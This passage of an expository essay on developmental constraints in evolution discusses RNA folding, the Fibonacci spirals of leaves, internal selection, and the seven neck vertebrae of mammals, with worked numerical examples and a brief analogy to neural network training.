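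These studies come close to carrying out Alberch's thought experiment on a molecule. If mutation between any two neighbouring sequences is equally likely in both directions, a lineage that mutates for long enough without selection will visit all sequences equally often, which amounts to G-sampling. P-sampling corresponds to the smoothly filled morphospace. The failure of P-sampling would not surprise Salazar-Ciudad, who sees no reason to expect equal variation. The success of G-sampling is more informative, because natural RNA has been under selection, which could have made it quite different from what G-sampling produces.

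One explanation for the match is that the structure does not matter to the organism, so selection does not act on it. Dingle, Schaper and Louis consider this unlikely, since the match persisted in a smaller set of molecules whose structure is known to be important. They suggest instead that many structures are good enough for a given job, so evolution tends to find a common one, and selection then improves the details of the sequence. Simulations support this account, showing that the average time before a structure first appears in a population is roughly proportional to 1/f(p). A structure 1,000 times rarer therefore takes about 1,000 times as long to appear, and by then selection may already have spread a different structure through the population.

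The 2021 study proposes G-sampling, which draws sequences at random, as the null model for detecting selection on RNA structure. If a structure is much more common in nature than among random sequences, selection may explain the difference. A null model that gave every structure an equal share would be misleading, because a structure can greatly exceed that share without selection if many sequences fold into it.

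### The reply to Salazar-Ciudad

Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues (2025) reply to Salazar-Ciudad in *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*. They grant that he has a point, especially about development, but keep the word "bias". They use it to mean that uniformly distributed mutations produce a non-uniform distribution of phenotypes with predictable properties, such as simple forms being more common. They acknowledge that real mutations are not uniform, but doubt that correcting for this would change the overall patterns much.

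The reply works because it makes no claim about variation without development. The remaining disagreement is also smaller than the dispute over the word "bias" suggests, because the distribution of phenotypes under random mutation is very close to what Salazar-Ciudad means by variational properties. Dingle and colleagues still call this distribution biased because it is uneven, so they still compare it with one in which all phenotypes are equally frequent, though they don't predict that phenotypes will be.

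Uniform mutation is harder to define for an organ than for RNA. The 2025 paper includes a model of how seal teeth develop, in which the "genotype" is a list of continuous quantities, such as the strengths of interactions between cells and genes. The researchers chose a range for each quantity by varying it until the teeth became unrealistic, then sampled evenly within the ranges. Teeth with few cusps, or points, arose much more often than teeth with many. But what counts as even depends on the scale, as it did for the snail shell. If a quantity runs from 1 to 100, half the draws exceed about 50 when it is sampled evenly, and half exceed 10 when its logarithm is. The choice of scale affects the exact frequencies, but it probably isn't the only reason for the bias toward simple teeth, because experiments that disrupt tooth development also tend to simplify teeth.

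The teeth of most mammal groups have nonetheless become more complex over evolutionary time. That trend departs from what random mutation alone would produce, and the researchers suggest that diet and other selective pressures overcame the tendency towards simple teeth.

Anyone claiming a bias must therefore specify the baseline. For example, natural RNA structures are an extremely biased sample of all possible structures, but a nearly unbiased sample of the structures that random sequences produce. The same choice arises for neural networks, where the baseline can treat either all functions or all weight settings as equally likely.

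## Constraints on form and constraints on adaptation

The 1985 definition did not specify a baseline, and biologists also disagreed about what a constraint restricts. In 1994 the philosopher Ron Amundson argued that defenders of the modern synthesis usually meant a limit on how well adapted an organism can be, whereas developmental biologists meant a limit on which forms can arise. He did not think agreeing on a definition would end the dispute, because the two sides were also trying to explain different things.

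### Two ways to find a constraint

Constraints on adaptation are familiar from optimality models, which Stephens and Krebs described in a 1986 book on how animals search for food. The researcher chooses a decision to analyse, such as which of two food sources a bird should visit, and a "currency", a measurable quantity that presumably contributes to fitness, such as the average rate of energy intake. The researcher also lists constraints in the environment, such as the distribution of food, and in the animal, such as the limits of its eyesight. The model then gives the best behaviour possible under these constraints, which the researcher compares with what the animal does.

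If the bird keeps choosing the poorer source, the researcher looks for a constraint that the model left out, and may discover that the bird cannot tell the two sources apart by sight. Once the model includes this limit, the bird's behaviour may be the best available to it. For anatomy, the same method would mean showing that a trait is worse than it could be and then tracing the shortfall to something unchangeable in development. Stephens and Krebs concluded that without a hypothesis about good design, there would be no basis for postulating any constraint.

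Developmental biologists instead begin with the embryo, studying how cells and tissues build a structure and which forms that process can produce. The diagram in Alberch's thought experiment had axes for an organism's measurements but none for its fitness. Murray's model of mammal coats derives the possible colour patterns from chemicals that react and spread through the skin, and does not include how well each pattern hides the animal.

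### Why leaves form Fibonacci spirals

Amundson illustrates the difference with phyllotaxis, the arrangement of leaves around a stem. In many plants each new leaf appears at a roughly constant angle from the one before, so the leaves form a spiral. Botanists describe the spiral with a fraction such as 3/5, which means that it circles the stem three times in five leaves and each leaf lies directly above the one five before it. Successive leaves in this pattern are 3/5 of a circle apart, which is 216 degrees in one direction or 144 in the other.

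The numbers in these fractions usually come from the Fibonacci series (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on), where each number is the sum of the two before it. The fractions 1/2, 2/3, 3/5, 5/8 and 8/13 give angles, measured the shorter way round, of 180, 120, 144, 135 and about 138.5 degrees. These angles approach the golden angle, about 137.5 degrees.

In the nineteenth century the American mathematician Chauncey Wright proposed that the golden angle is adaptive because it is an irrational fraction of a circle, so no leaf would lie exactly above another and block the overhead sun. D'Arcy Thompson, who wrote a classic book on the mathematics of biological form, objected that infinitely many other angles have this property. He also pointed out that the patterns closest to the golden angle are much rarer than simple ones whose leaves often overlap.

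Mitchison (1977), in *Phyllotaxis and the Fibonacci Series*, explained the numbers without referring to sunlight. He assumed that new leaves form near the growing tip of the stem, that existing leaves prevent others from forming too close to them, and that the tip gradually widens as the plant grows. We can see what follows by picturing the surface of the stem unrolled into a flat strip, with the leaves drawn as equal circles in a regular pattern. The newest leaf is numbered 0, and the older ones are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on down the stem.

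Suppose leaf 0 touches leaf *m* on one side and leaf *n* on the other, with *n* greater than *m*. Because the pattern is regular, the step from leaf *n* to leaf *m* + *n* is the same as the step from leaf 0 to leaf *m*. If *x* is a leaf's sideways distance from leaf 0, counted as negative on one side, then

x(m + n) = x(m) + x(n)

As the stem widens, the spiral becomes flatter and older leaves move closer to leaf 0. The next leaf to touch leaf 0 is leaf *m* + *n*, which sits just below the gap between leaves *m* and *n*. Leaf *m* is farther to the side than leaf *n*, so x(m) + x(n) has the same sign as x(m), and the new neighbour replaces leaf *m*. The leaves touching leaf 0 change from *m* and *n* to *n* and *m* + *n*, which is the rule that generates the Fibonacci series. A plant that starts with contacts 1 and 2 will move to 2 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 5 and 8. Each change requires the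 stem to become about 1.6 times as wide, so all three require about a fourfold widening.

The Fibonacci pattern breaks up if the stem widens too quickly, and a different arrangement of the first leaves can lead to another series, such as 1, 3, 4, 7, 11, with an angle of about 99.5 degrees. An experiment supports the assumption about spacing. When researchers made a cut that isolated a young leaf from the site where the next would form, the new leaf appeared closer to the cut, as if the cut had blocked an influence from its neighbour. Mitchison also simulated an inhibiting chemical that spreads from each leaf. Fibonacci patterns appeared at every gradient steepness he tried, so the result does not depend on treating leaves as touching circles.

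### Effects on light capture

A pattern that a plant cannot easily change might still put it at a disadvantage. In 1988 Karl Niklas simulated plants that had the same number of leaves and total leaf area but different spiral patterns. Some patterns captured significantly less light, especially in rosettes, where the leaves grow close together near the ground. But changes in stem length and in leaf shape and tilt could make up the difference, so Niklas concluded that phyllotaxis is a "limiting factor" and not a developmental constraint in the strict sense.

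Amundson objects that this conclusion makes sense only if a constraint has to reduce adaptation. A longer stem may let more light reach the leaves, but it does not increase the number of spiral patterns the growing tip can produce. Niklas could call the plant's form unconstrained only by treating leaf position, stem length and leaf tilt as a single unit. These traits all affect light capture, but development does not tie them together. If it did, they could not vary independently and compensate for one another. Under Niklas's definition, if two patterns were equally fixed in development but the plant could compensate for one of them, only the other would count as a constraint.

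The two studies are compatible. Mitchison explains a constraint on form, and Niklas shows that it need not be a constraint on adaptation.

Later work supports much of this, but Amundson's description of the patterns as invariant within a species is too strong for some plants. *Leaf phyllotaxis* (Valladares and Brites, 2004) modelled shoots of four species in three dimensions. Angles between successive leaves ranged from 100 to 154 degrees within each species, yet the shoots intercepted light equally well. Leaf angle is therefore better understood as strongly biased than as fixed.

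When Valladares and Brites placed the leaves in opposite pairs, with each pair at right angles to the next, light interception fell by 40 to 50 percent. Researchers therefore have to show compensation separately for each leaf pattern and each kind of plant. Even where compensation restores light interception, it may have other drawbacks, since a longer stem takes more material to build.

### When a constraint on form limits adaptation

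A constraint on form limits adaptation only if selection would favour a form that development prevents over those it allows. Suppose that in some environment the best form development allows has a fitness of 1.00, and the best form it prevents would have a fitness of 0.95. The constraint does not limit adaptation there. If the climate changes and the prevented form's fitness would now be 1.05, the same constraint does limit adaptation, even though development has not changed.

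A population can also be poorly adapted without any constraint on form. Its environment may have changed too recently for selection to have adapted it to the new conditions.

The condition is hard to test because nobody can measure the fitness of a form that does not exist. Some cases are still easy to judge. If development prevented immunity to a disease that kills the young, that immunity would almost certainly have been useful. But Amundson doubts that anyone could establish whether four-legged vertebrates would have been better off with two bones in the upper part of each limb instead of one.

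The dispute over lost toes shows how easily researchers can confuse the two kinds of constraint. Alberch and Gale asked why frogs and salamanders lose different toes, which is a question about form. Galis, van Alphen and Metz (2002), in *Why Five Fingers?*, mainly ask why the number of digits so rarely increases, even where an extra one would help. Between 1 and 2 in 1,000 human babies are born with an extra finger or toe, so development can produce the variant. Extra digits would also help some animals, since moles and pandas have evolved digit-like structures from other small bones. Galis and colleagues argue that mutations for a true extra digit usually harm other parts of the body, so selection removes them. This would limit adaptation, but it does not answer Alberch and Gale's question. Nuño de la Rosa and Müller therefore see the dispute as a clash between two notions of constraint.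 The two groups also disagree about mechanism. Alberch and Gale attributed the loss of the last-formed digit to a shortage of cells. Galis and colleagues suggest that changing this digit disturbs the rest of the embryo least, and that it is usually the smallest and so the easiest to destroy.

### Soft adaptationism, hard adaptationism and neutralism

Because direct tests are so difficult, biologists' expectations about how much constraints reduce adaptation depend partly on how much they think small differences in form matter for fitness. The view Amundson calls soft adaptationism holds that every trait affects fitness, so selection acts on its variants, or would if there were any. A soft adaptationist may believe that constraints on form are strong, and will expect most of them to leave organisms less well adapted.

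Hard adaptationism also holds that selection has overcome these constraints. If nearly every constraint on form lowers fitness, and selection has removed those that do, the few that remain are those that happen to permit the best forms. On this view, a trait's adaptive value explains why it exists.

Neutralism holds that many differences in form have no effect on fitness, so a constraint on form may well not reduce fitness. A neutral trait can become common through genetic drift, which biologists often equate with neutralism, but it can also be common because development seldom produces anything else. Drift would tend to leave different variants in isolated populations, whereas a shared developmental constraint would tend to produce the same variant in all of them.

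These views predict different patterns in a morphospace where height represents fitness. Hard adaptationists expect a steep landscape with the clusters of existing forms on its peaks. Soft adaptationists who accept strong constraints also expect a steep landscape, but with clusters that only partly match its peaks. Neutralists expect large flat areas, where fitness does not determine the positions of the clusters.

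Leaf angles offer a partial test. Strauss, Lempe and colleagues (2019), in *Phyllotaxis*, simulated rosettes with up to 30 leaves at angles from 0 to 180 degrees, in quarter-degree steps. Rosettes with the golden angle captured as much light as any, but so did those with several other angles, including 99.5 and about 151 degrees, which also occur in nature. Light capture dropped sharply at simple fractions of a circle, such as 120 and 180 degrees, where leaves shade one another. The golden angle therefore does reduce shading, as Chauncey Wright argued, but he was wrong to single it out.

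Hard adaptationism fits the finding that common spiral angles lie on peaks. Selection may also explain why opposite pairs at right angles are scarce among rosette plants, which lack a long stem to separate their leaves. But light capture cannot explain why the golden angle is much more common than other angles that capture light equally well, just as the loss cannot explain why training reaches one of several networks with equal loss. Mitchison's model offers an explanation, because the starting arrangement that leads to the golden angle is probably the most common one. Strauss and colleagues suggest that if selection was involved, it more likely favoured the spacing mechanism than a particular angle. The mechanism may also be widespread because it is stable and easy for development to produce.

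A hard adaptationist could answer that light is the wrong benefit to measure. In *Biophysical optimality of the golden angle in phyllotaxis*, Okabe (2015) argues that plants are at a disadvantage when they change from one leaf pattern to another as they grow, for example in connecting the tissue that carries water and food. In Okabe's model, the golden angle minimizes this disadvantage. Okabe also objects that developmental models do not easily explain why the angle is so constant. However, Okabe assumes that regular leaf patterns result from optimal adaptation. The paper identifies a possible advantage of the golden angle but does not show whether selection for that advantage produced the angle.

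### The adaptationist reply

Adaptationists can reply that a constraint matters to evolution only if it reduces fitness, and that they have always accepted such constraints. Richard Dawkins lists several reasons why adaptation is imperfect, including recent changes in the environment, the materials that traits require and a lack of suitable genetic variation. He grants that no mammal will grow an angel's wings unless its embryonic development can change to produce them. Developmental constraints would then be one more limit that adaptationists already accept, and a constraint that did not reduce fitness would interest only embryologists.

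Part of this reply is correct. Knowing how an embryo builds a limb does not establish whether a different limb would have been better. Adaptation is a relation between organism and environment, and Amundson compares the embryologist, who studies only the organism, to a climatologist, who studies only the environment. Someone who only wants to know how well adapted an organism is can ignore a constraint that does not make it less well adapted.

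But evolutionary biologists also want to explain why organisms have the forms they do, and a constraint that doesn't reduce fitness can be an important part of that explanation. When several forms are equally fit, selection doesn't explain why one is more common than another. Researchers looking for shortfalls would also miss such constraints. If longer stems fully compensated for an inefficient leaf pattern, they would find no shortfall in light capture and have no reason to study how the leaves form. Mitchison explained the pattern without any hypothesis about good design, so Stephens and Krebs's claim is false for constraints on form.

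Amundson also objects that a list like Dawkins's treats development as a black box. It does not distinguish a variant that embryos cannot produce from one for which the right mutation has not yet occurred. The distinction matters for prediction, because a larger population or a longer wait may supply the missing mutation, but neither will produce a form that development cannot make unless development itself changes.

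Developmental biologists still have to show that the details of development change our explanations of evolution, and Amundson does not claim that they have. Leaving a process in a black box can be good science. Darwin did it with inheritance, whose mechanism he did not know. The leaf spirals are a promising example, but biologists can model them with circles on a strip, and few organs are that simple.

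## Generative constraints, selective constraints and internal selection

Biologists call a constraint generative when a form is missing because development seldom or never produces it, and selective when development produces the form but selection then removes it. This distinction concerns how a restriction comes about, whereas Amundson's distinction between form and adaptation concerns what is restricted.

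Counting adults cannot separate the two. Let *p* be the share of embryos that start out with a variant, *s* their chance of reaching adulthood, and *s̄* the average chance for all embryos. The share of adults with the variant is then

a = p × s / s̄

If 2 percent of adults have a variant, 2 percent of embryos may have had it and survived as well as the others, or 10 percent may have had it and survived only a fifth as often as average. If conditions change so that carriers survive as well as everyone else, the variant will stay at 2 percent of adults in the first case but rise to 10 percent within a generation in the second. A training run might likewise miss a zero-loss solution because the optimizer never reaches it, or because the solution is unstable and the optimizer doesn't stay there.

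### Richardson and Chipman's classification

Richardson and Chipman (2003), in *Developmental Constraints in a Comparative Framework*, define developmental constraints as those that affect the processes shaping the embryo. They divide these constraints into generative and selective branches, with four types in each.

| Branch | Type | What limits the variants |
|---|---|---|
| Generative | Historical | The group's existing form and patterning mechanisms leave only some pathways open |
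| Generative | Developmental buffering | Feedback absorbs genetic changes, so they do not alter the phenotype |
| Generative | Genetic | Mutation and recombination supply some genotypes more often than others |
| Generative | Physical | Physical properties of the egg, the embryo or its surroundings limit or bias change |
| Selective | Horizontal | A change in one pathway harms the many other processes that the pathway influences |
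| Selective | Vertical | A change at an early stage disturbs several later stages |
| Selective | Structural | Organisms that exceed a physical limit survive less well |
| Selective | Functional | Different systems must work together, so a change in one impairs the whole |

Physical laws can cause either generative or selective constraints. A small egg may not hold enough material for an embryo to form a large organ, which would be a generative constraint. If an animal grows too heavy for its legs and dies, the constraint is selective.

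Richardson and Chipman admit that biologists cannot always clearly separate generative from selective constraints. In the dispute over lost toes, for example, one account holds that the embryo forms the beginnings of a toe and then destroys them. No animal dies, so selection among animals has removed nothing, and the constraint looks generative. But if we count toes rather than animals, the constraint looks selective, because the toe started to form before the embryo eliminated it.

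They also treat every claim about a constraint as a claim about how often a particular change from the ancestral condition occurs, relative to other changes. The same change may therefore be common in one group and rare in another. For example, frogs tend to lose the first toe, but salamanders do not.

### Internal selection from Whyte to Arthur

Most selective constraints in the table arise because the parts of an organism have to fit together, and they depend little on weather, predators or food. Fusco traces the idea that this is a distinct kind of selection back to *Internal Factors in Evolution*, a 1965 book by the physicist and philosopher Lancelot Law Whyte.

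Whyte used the term "coordinative conditions" for the rules of arrangement in space and time that an organism's internal parts and processes must satisfy for it to live in any suitable environment. He thought these conditions defined a single mathematical form of order, which each species realized in its own way. In his account, a mutation went through a protected phase inside the organism before external selection acted on it, based on how well the organism competed and reproduced in its surroundings.

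Wallace Arthur revived the idea in 1997 without requiring a universal order. In his definition, which Fusco quotes, internal selection occurs when genotypes differ in fitness "because they differ in their degree of internal coordination". Arthur expected these fitness differences to stay roughly constant across a wide range of environments, a prediction biologists can test. For example, an embryo whose heart does not connect to its blood vessels will die whatever its surroundings, whereas a pale moth may survive well on pale bark and badly on dark bark.

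Cao and colleagues give an example from vertebrates. The notochord, a rod of tissue along the embryo's back, releases a protein called Sonic hedgehog, which the embryo needs to pattern the neural tube and the blocks of tissue beside it. Embryos with too little of this protein die before maturity, very likely in any environment, so internal selection probably keeps it at an adequate level.

Fusco regards internal selection as ordinary natural selection on a special kind of trait, namely how well an organism's parts work together. The word "internal" can suggest that something inside the organism does the selecting, but Fusco rejects this idea as circular. How well the parts work together is one of the traits that affect an organism's survival, so it cannot also be the agent that selects among organisms. If it could, a moth's colour could also be the agent of selection on that colour.

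He illustrates this with two genes. Allele *X* of the first works well with allele *Y* of the second, and *x* works well with *y*, but the mixed combinations work badly. Suppose well-matched organisms have a fitness of 1 and mismatched ones a fitness of 0.5. If 90 percent of the population has *Y*, distributed independently of the first gene, then organisms with *X* have an average fitness of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and those with *x* an average of 0.55. If only 10 percent has *Y*, organisms with *X* average 0.55 and those with *x* average 0.95. At the level of the gene, the rest of the genome is an environment that determines which allele does better, while at the level of the organism, natural selection favours some combinations of alleles over others.

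Embryo models, which are clumps of stem cells that form some of an embryo's structures, show failures on which internal selection could act. According to Cao and colleagues, 70 to 95 percent of the clumps form properly when the target is an early stage or a simple structure, but usually only 0.1 to 2 percent do when the target is a complete early embryo with its supporting tissues. Cao and colleagues suggest that longer and more complex development gives more chances for something to go wrong. If each step succeeded 90 percent of the time, a clump would complete three steps 73 percent of the time and 40 steps only 1.5 percent of the time. However, the clumps do not reproduce, so they cannot evolve. Some may also fail because the dish lacks something a womb would supply, rather than because of poor internal coordination.

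### Where production ends and selection begins

Fusco places the boundary between production and sorting at fertilization, when an individual's development starts. Anything that changes which individuals remain after that is sorting, by chance or by selection. He sees no reason to treat an embryo's life as mere preparation for an organism that later faces environmental selection. He proposes the term "reproductive constraint" for a bias affecting which developmental trajectories begin. A trajectory is the course an individual follows from egg to adult.

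One source of such a bias is what parents pass on, including the egg's physical make-up as well as genes. The sea urchin *Clypeaster rosaceus* can develop directly or indirectly, depending on the size of the egg. If a population produced eggs of only one size, one of these routes would be closed to it. Interactions among genes, cells and tissues are another source, because they determine which trajectories are open to a given egg. Fusco's narrower definition therefore still covers cases like Alberch and Gale's experiment. An embryo that forms fewer toes after losing cells has followed a different trajectory rather than died, so the bias in which toe it loses is a constraint.

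Selection at one stage of life also limits what selection can act on at the next. If some insects die as young larvae, selection on older larvae can act only on the survivors. Fusco describes this as selection constraining selection. Menser reports that Maynard Smith and colleagues had made a similar point about kangaroos, arguing that selection for good leaping biases the variants on which later selection can act. Neither case is a bias in the production of variants, though both are constraints in the everyday sense of the word.

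The difficult cases are embryos that begin to develop and then die. A fruit fly embryo that lacks a set of genes called the Bithorax complex is normal at the front, but the second segment of its thorax repeats all the way to the rear, and it never hatches. Someone who counts only adult flies will find none with legs along the abdomen and may call this gap a developmental constraint. But the altered body does start to form in the embryo, then fails because the change does not fit with the fly's other genes. Fusco concludes that "internal selection" describes the cause of the gap and "developmental constraint" its consequence.

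Reeve and Sherman, by contrast, defined a developmental constraint by reduced survival. They had noticed that many of the constraints cited by critics of adaptationism were features that selection maintains. Suppose we would expect 100 of every 1,000 embryos to have a certain variant, but only 10 do, and only 1 of those survives. Fusco would call the drop from 100 to 10 a constraint and the drop from 10 to 1 selection. Reeve and Sherman would call the drop from 10 to 1 the constraint, and their definition does not cover the drop from 100 to 10.

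Cao and colleagues agree with Fusco that differences in embryos' survival are a form of selection, and they point out that the two kinds of limit require different evidence. Selection acts on variants that arise, so biologists can in principle observe them and record which ones die. A limit on production concerns forms that scientists can imagine but development does not make, so it is inherently harder to establish. In the numerical example, we could count the 10 embryos and the 1 survivor, but the expected 100 depends on which baseline we choose.

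Fusco's boundary is more useful for explaining why a form is missing, because it separates two causes. It is also harder to apply, because biologists would have to observe individuals from fertilization onward, and in mammals the early stages happen out of sight.

### The seven neck vertebrae of mammals

Almost all mammals, including giraffes, mice and whales, have seven neck vertebrae. The exceptions are sloths and manatees. The number varies considerably in birds, reptiles and amphibians, and mammals vary in the number of vertebrae elsewhere in the spine. A biologist who examined only adult mammals might conclude that their embryos can hardly produce any other number of neck vertebrae.

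Human embryos often vary in their neck vertebrae. The most common variant is a cervical rib, a rib on the seventh neck vertebra, which forms when that vertebra develops partly or entirely as a chest vertebra. In *Extreme selection in humans against homeotic transformations of cervical vertebrae*, Galis, Van Dooren and colleagues (2006) examined X-rays of 598 deceased fetuses and infants autopsied at an Amsterdam hospital. Among those they could assess, 54.8 percent had a cervical rib. The highest rate in any survey of adults was 1.1 percent.

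Galis and colleagues used typical death rates for Western Europe to estimate how many carriers die. They assumed that 15 percent of recognized pregnancies end in death before birth, that 1 percent of babies die in their first year, and that almost nobody dies between then and maturity. To avoid overstating the effect, they used the low end of the confidence interval for the rate of cervical ribs among the dead (50.5 percent) and the high end for adults (2.0 percent). These figures give the following result for 10,000 recognized pregnancies.

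| | With a cervical rib | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized pregnancies | 969 | 9,031 |
| Deaths before birth | 758 | 742 |
| Deaths in the first year | 43 | 42 |
| Alive at age one | 168 | 8,247 |

At least 78 percent of carriers die before birth and 83 percent before the age of one, compared with 9 percent of those without a cervical rib. In the earlier formula, *p* is 0.097, *s* is 0.174 and *s̄* is 0.84, which gives 2 percent of adults. Development produces the variant in roughly one recognized pregnancy in ten, and early death reduces it to one adult in fifty. Most of the shortage therefore comes from selection, although a count of adults alone makes it look like a limit on what development produces.

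The true death rate is probably higher. With the central estimates of 54.8 and 1.1 percent, the same calculation gives about 90 percent. The largest survey of adults, with more than 4.3 million X-rays, found cervical ribs in only 0.21 percent, which would mean that about 98 percent of carriers die.

All these estimates assume that the autopsies were representative of every recognized pregnancy that fails. Many fail before the fourteenth week, when ribs are still too undeveloped to show reliably on an X-ray. Within the sample, the rate of cervical ribs did not change with age at death, which is some reassurance. Even if the sample greatly overstated the rate, and only 25 percent of all those who died had a cervical rib, about 70 percent of carriers would still die before the age of one.

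Galis and colleagues found several reasons to doubt other researchers' suggestion that cervical ribs are common in fetuses because they later fuse with the vertebra and disappear. Infants who died after birth had cervical ribs about as often as fetuses did, and nobody has documented traces of such fusion in normal adult vertebrae. A Spanish study of 25,949 healthy girls found cervical ribs in only 0.5 percent, within the adult range. If the ribs disappeared gradually during childhood, the rate should have been higher.

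The rib itself is rarely dangerous. It can press on nerves and arteries, but this usually causes trouble only in adults. Galis and colleagues attribute the deaths to other abnormalities that often accompany it, such as missing kidneys or a neural tube that has not closed. Among the dead who had several abnormalities, at least one of them major, 63.6 percent had cervical ribs. The rate was similar in single-gene disorders and in those that involve an entire chromosome, so one altered gene can produce both the rib and the malformations (pleiotropy). Judging by the same figures, roughly 40 percent or more of the other fetuses and infants also had cervical ribs, so known malformations are not the whole explanation, and some of the harm may have gone unrecorded.

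For comparison, at the boundary between the chest and the lower back, 5.6 percent of the fetuses and infants who died had a missing or very small twelfth rib, compared with 3.0 percent of adults. At most 40 percent of people with this variant die before the age of one, and it had no significant association with other malformations. Embryos establish this boundary later than the one at the base of the neck, at a stage when their parts may interact less. The number of chest vertebrae also varies more among mammal species than the number of neck vertebrae, as we would expect if selection against changes is weaker there.

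*Evo-devo of the human vertebral column* reports on a larger sample of 1,389 fetuses and infants who had died. Most had cervical ribs, and the more abnormal the pattern of vertebrae, the more numerous and severe the other malformations. Galis and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which 88.9 percent of humans with extra fingers or toes were dead at birth.

They still call the neck a developmental constraint, though not one of "forbidden morphologies". It counts as internal selection in Fusco's classification but as a constraint under Reeve and Sherman's definition. The disagreement comes partly from how we describe the variant. Embryos often develop a changed neck, so its rarity in adults is due to selection. But they much less often develop a changed neck in an otherwise healthy body, and the rarity of that combination is a bias in production. A selective constraint on one trait can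 thus depend on a generative constraint on how traits combine.

### Four tests from the 1985 paper

Maynard Smith and colleagues suggested four ways to tell developmental constraints from selective ones: seeing whether a trait could have been predicted from its usefulness, measuring selection on it, measuring its heritable variation, and comparing species. The neck vertebrae show that each test can give the wrong answer.

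If biologists predict which form would be best for an organism and then find that form, selection becomes a more likely explanation, whereas a failed prediction makes a constraint more likely. The prediction has to come first, because it's easy to invent another adaptive story after one has failed, as happened with the bluebirds. Even a successful prediction may not explain much. Biologists can correctly predict from the need to avoid shade that leaves will grow at the golden angle, but several other angles would work equally well.

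The neck illustrates the opposite error. Giraffes and whales use their necks so differently that nobody would predict from function that both should have seven vertebrae. This is evidence against selection for how the neck works, but not against every adaptive explanation. In *Why do almost all mammals have seven cervical vertebrae?* (1999), Galis had proposed that changes in the neck are harmful because they come with stillbirth and childhood cancer. That hypothesis predicts heavy losses among carriers, which the 2006 study found. The prediction was not completely blind, since anatomists had reported frequent cervical ribs in dead fetuses since 1898.

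Measuring selection directly avoids some of this guesswork. Svensson (2023) reviews the history of a method that Lande and Arnold published in 1983, which estimates how several related traits affect fitness at the same time. With two traits, *z*₁ and *z*₂, the equation for relative fitness *w* is

w = c + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here *c* is a constant, and each β measures the effect of one trait while the other stays the same. Suppose 80 of 100 embryos with an extra rib have a fatal heart defect, compared with 5 of 100 without the rib. If every embryo without the defect lives, 20 percent of those with the rib survive, compared with 95 percent of those without it. Among embryos with normal hearts, the rib makes no difference to survival, so its β is zero. Selection still removes the rib because it often occurs with the heart defect.

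Strong selection can explain why a trait stays the same even if development has no bias in the variants it produces. But the measured strength of selection depends on the life stage at which measurement starts. A study of adults would find little selection against cervical ribs, because most carriers die before adulthood. Biologists also cannot measure selection against a variant that never appears, and selection among existing variants does not show that development could produce others. Selection today may also differ from the selection that first fixed the trait.

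Svensson notes that genetic variation affects how a population evolves in response to selection, but not how strong the selection is. If selection consistently favours longer legs but they do not lengthen over the generations, the population may lack the necessary heritable variation. Biologists measure this variation as well as selection, because a lack of variation may point to a developmental constraint.

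Much depends on how researchers measure the variation. Hansen, Pélabon and Houle (2011), in *Heritability is not Evolvability*, distinguish two measures that are easy to confuse. Both use the additive genetic variance *V*ₐ, roughly the part of the variation that offspring predictably inherit from their parents. Heritability divides it by the total variance *V*ₚ, while evolvability divides it by the square of the trait's average *m*:

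h² = Vₐ / Vₚ

e = Vₐ / m²

Evolvability is the proportional change we should expect under one unit of selection. For example, suppose two traits both average 100. The first has an additive variance of 4 and a total variance of 5, so its heritability is 0.8 and its evolvability is 0.0004. The second has an additive variance of 100 and a total variance of 1,000, so its heritability is only 0.1 but its evolvability is 0.01. A researcher who looked only at heritability would suspect a constraint on the second trait, even though it can change 25 times as much as the first, in proportion to its average, under the same selection.

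Failing to find variation is also weak evidence that none exists. If one individual in 1,000 has a variant, a random sample of 1,000 will miss it 37 percent of the time. Even if a variant is truly absent in adults, selection may have removed it at an earlier stage. Adult humans show very little variation in the number of neck vertebrae, although about a tenth of recognized pregnancies involve a cervical rib. Researchers would then have to ask how much of the embryonic variation is heritable. Some of it comes from new errors in chromosome number, and carriers who die before reproducing cannot pass on the rest.

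Comparing species can provide evidence against external selection, but it doesn't show whether development fails to produce a variant or the variant dies before birth. If a trait stays the same in species that live in very different ways, as the number of neck vertebrae does in giraffes, moles and whales, selection by the outside environment is an unlikely explanation. A developmental constraint could explain the uniformity. But Arthur expected internal selection to stay constant across environments too, so it could produce the same pattern.

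Leroi et al. (1994) asked whether comparing species can reveal evolutionary mechanisms such as selection, drift, mutation and migration. One difficulty is that species resemble one another partly because they share ancestors. Most of the thousands of mammal species with seven neck vertebrae inherited that number from a common ancestor, so they are not independent results.

Richardson and Chipman reduce this problem by studying changes on an evolutionary tree instead of counting species. They infer a constraint when a change has occurred more or less often than expected, given where it appears on the tree and which selection pressures go with it. Their test case is the number of bones in the fingers and toes of reptiles, birds and mammals. Suppose 20 lineages independently took to the water, but only 2 evolved extra finger bones. The other 18 would suggest a constraint, assuming that longer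 flippers with extra bones would have helped them. If that assumption is wrong, a lack of selection for extra bones could be mistaken for a constraint. Even if it is right, the count would not show whether the extra bones never formed or came with fatal defects.

*Breaking the constraint on the number of cervical vertebrae in mammals* proposes that sloths and manatees departed from the usual seven neck vertebrae because their very low activity and metabolic rates weaken selection against changes in the neck. This fits the idea that mammals in general produce such variants but selection removes them. However, there are only two exceptional groups, and other explanations are possible. For example, sloth development may have changed so that an altered neck no longer brings other malformations with it. Comparing sloth fetuses that die with those that survive could test both explanations. Neither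 would hold if altered necks occurred with malformations and early death in sloths, as they do in humans.

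## Universal or local, bias or absolute limit

Nearly every mammal species has seven neck vertebrae, yet about one recognized human pregnancy in ten involves an extra rib on the seventh. A constraint can therefore hold across almost all species without holding strictly in embryos. Biologists who confuse how widely a constraint holds with how strictly it holds may assume that a constraint found everywhere is unbreakable, or that one with exceptions is unimportant.

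Menser says that Maynard Smith and colleagues treated scope and "bindingness" as logically independent. Scope is the range of organisms a constraint covers. Bindingness, or strength, is how much the constraint lowers the rate at which a variant arises, down to zero in the extreme case.

### How widely a constraint holds

A universal constraint holds wherever its conditions are met. One example is the law of the lever, under which a limb gains speed only by losing force. Jellyfish have no bones to serve as levers, but the law would apply to them if they did.

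Palms' lack of secondary thickening is a local constraint. An oak thickens through its cambium, a layer of dividing cells beneath the bark. A palm has no cambium and widens its stem mainly near the growing tip, so the trunk below cannot thicken enough to support an ever larger crown.

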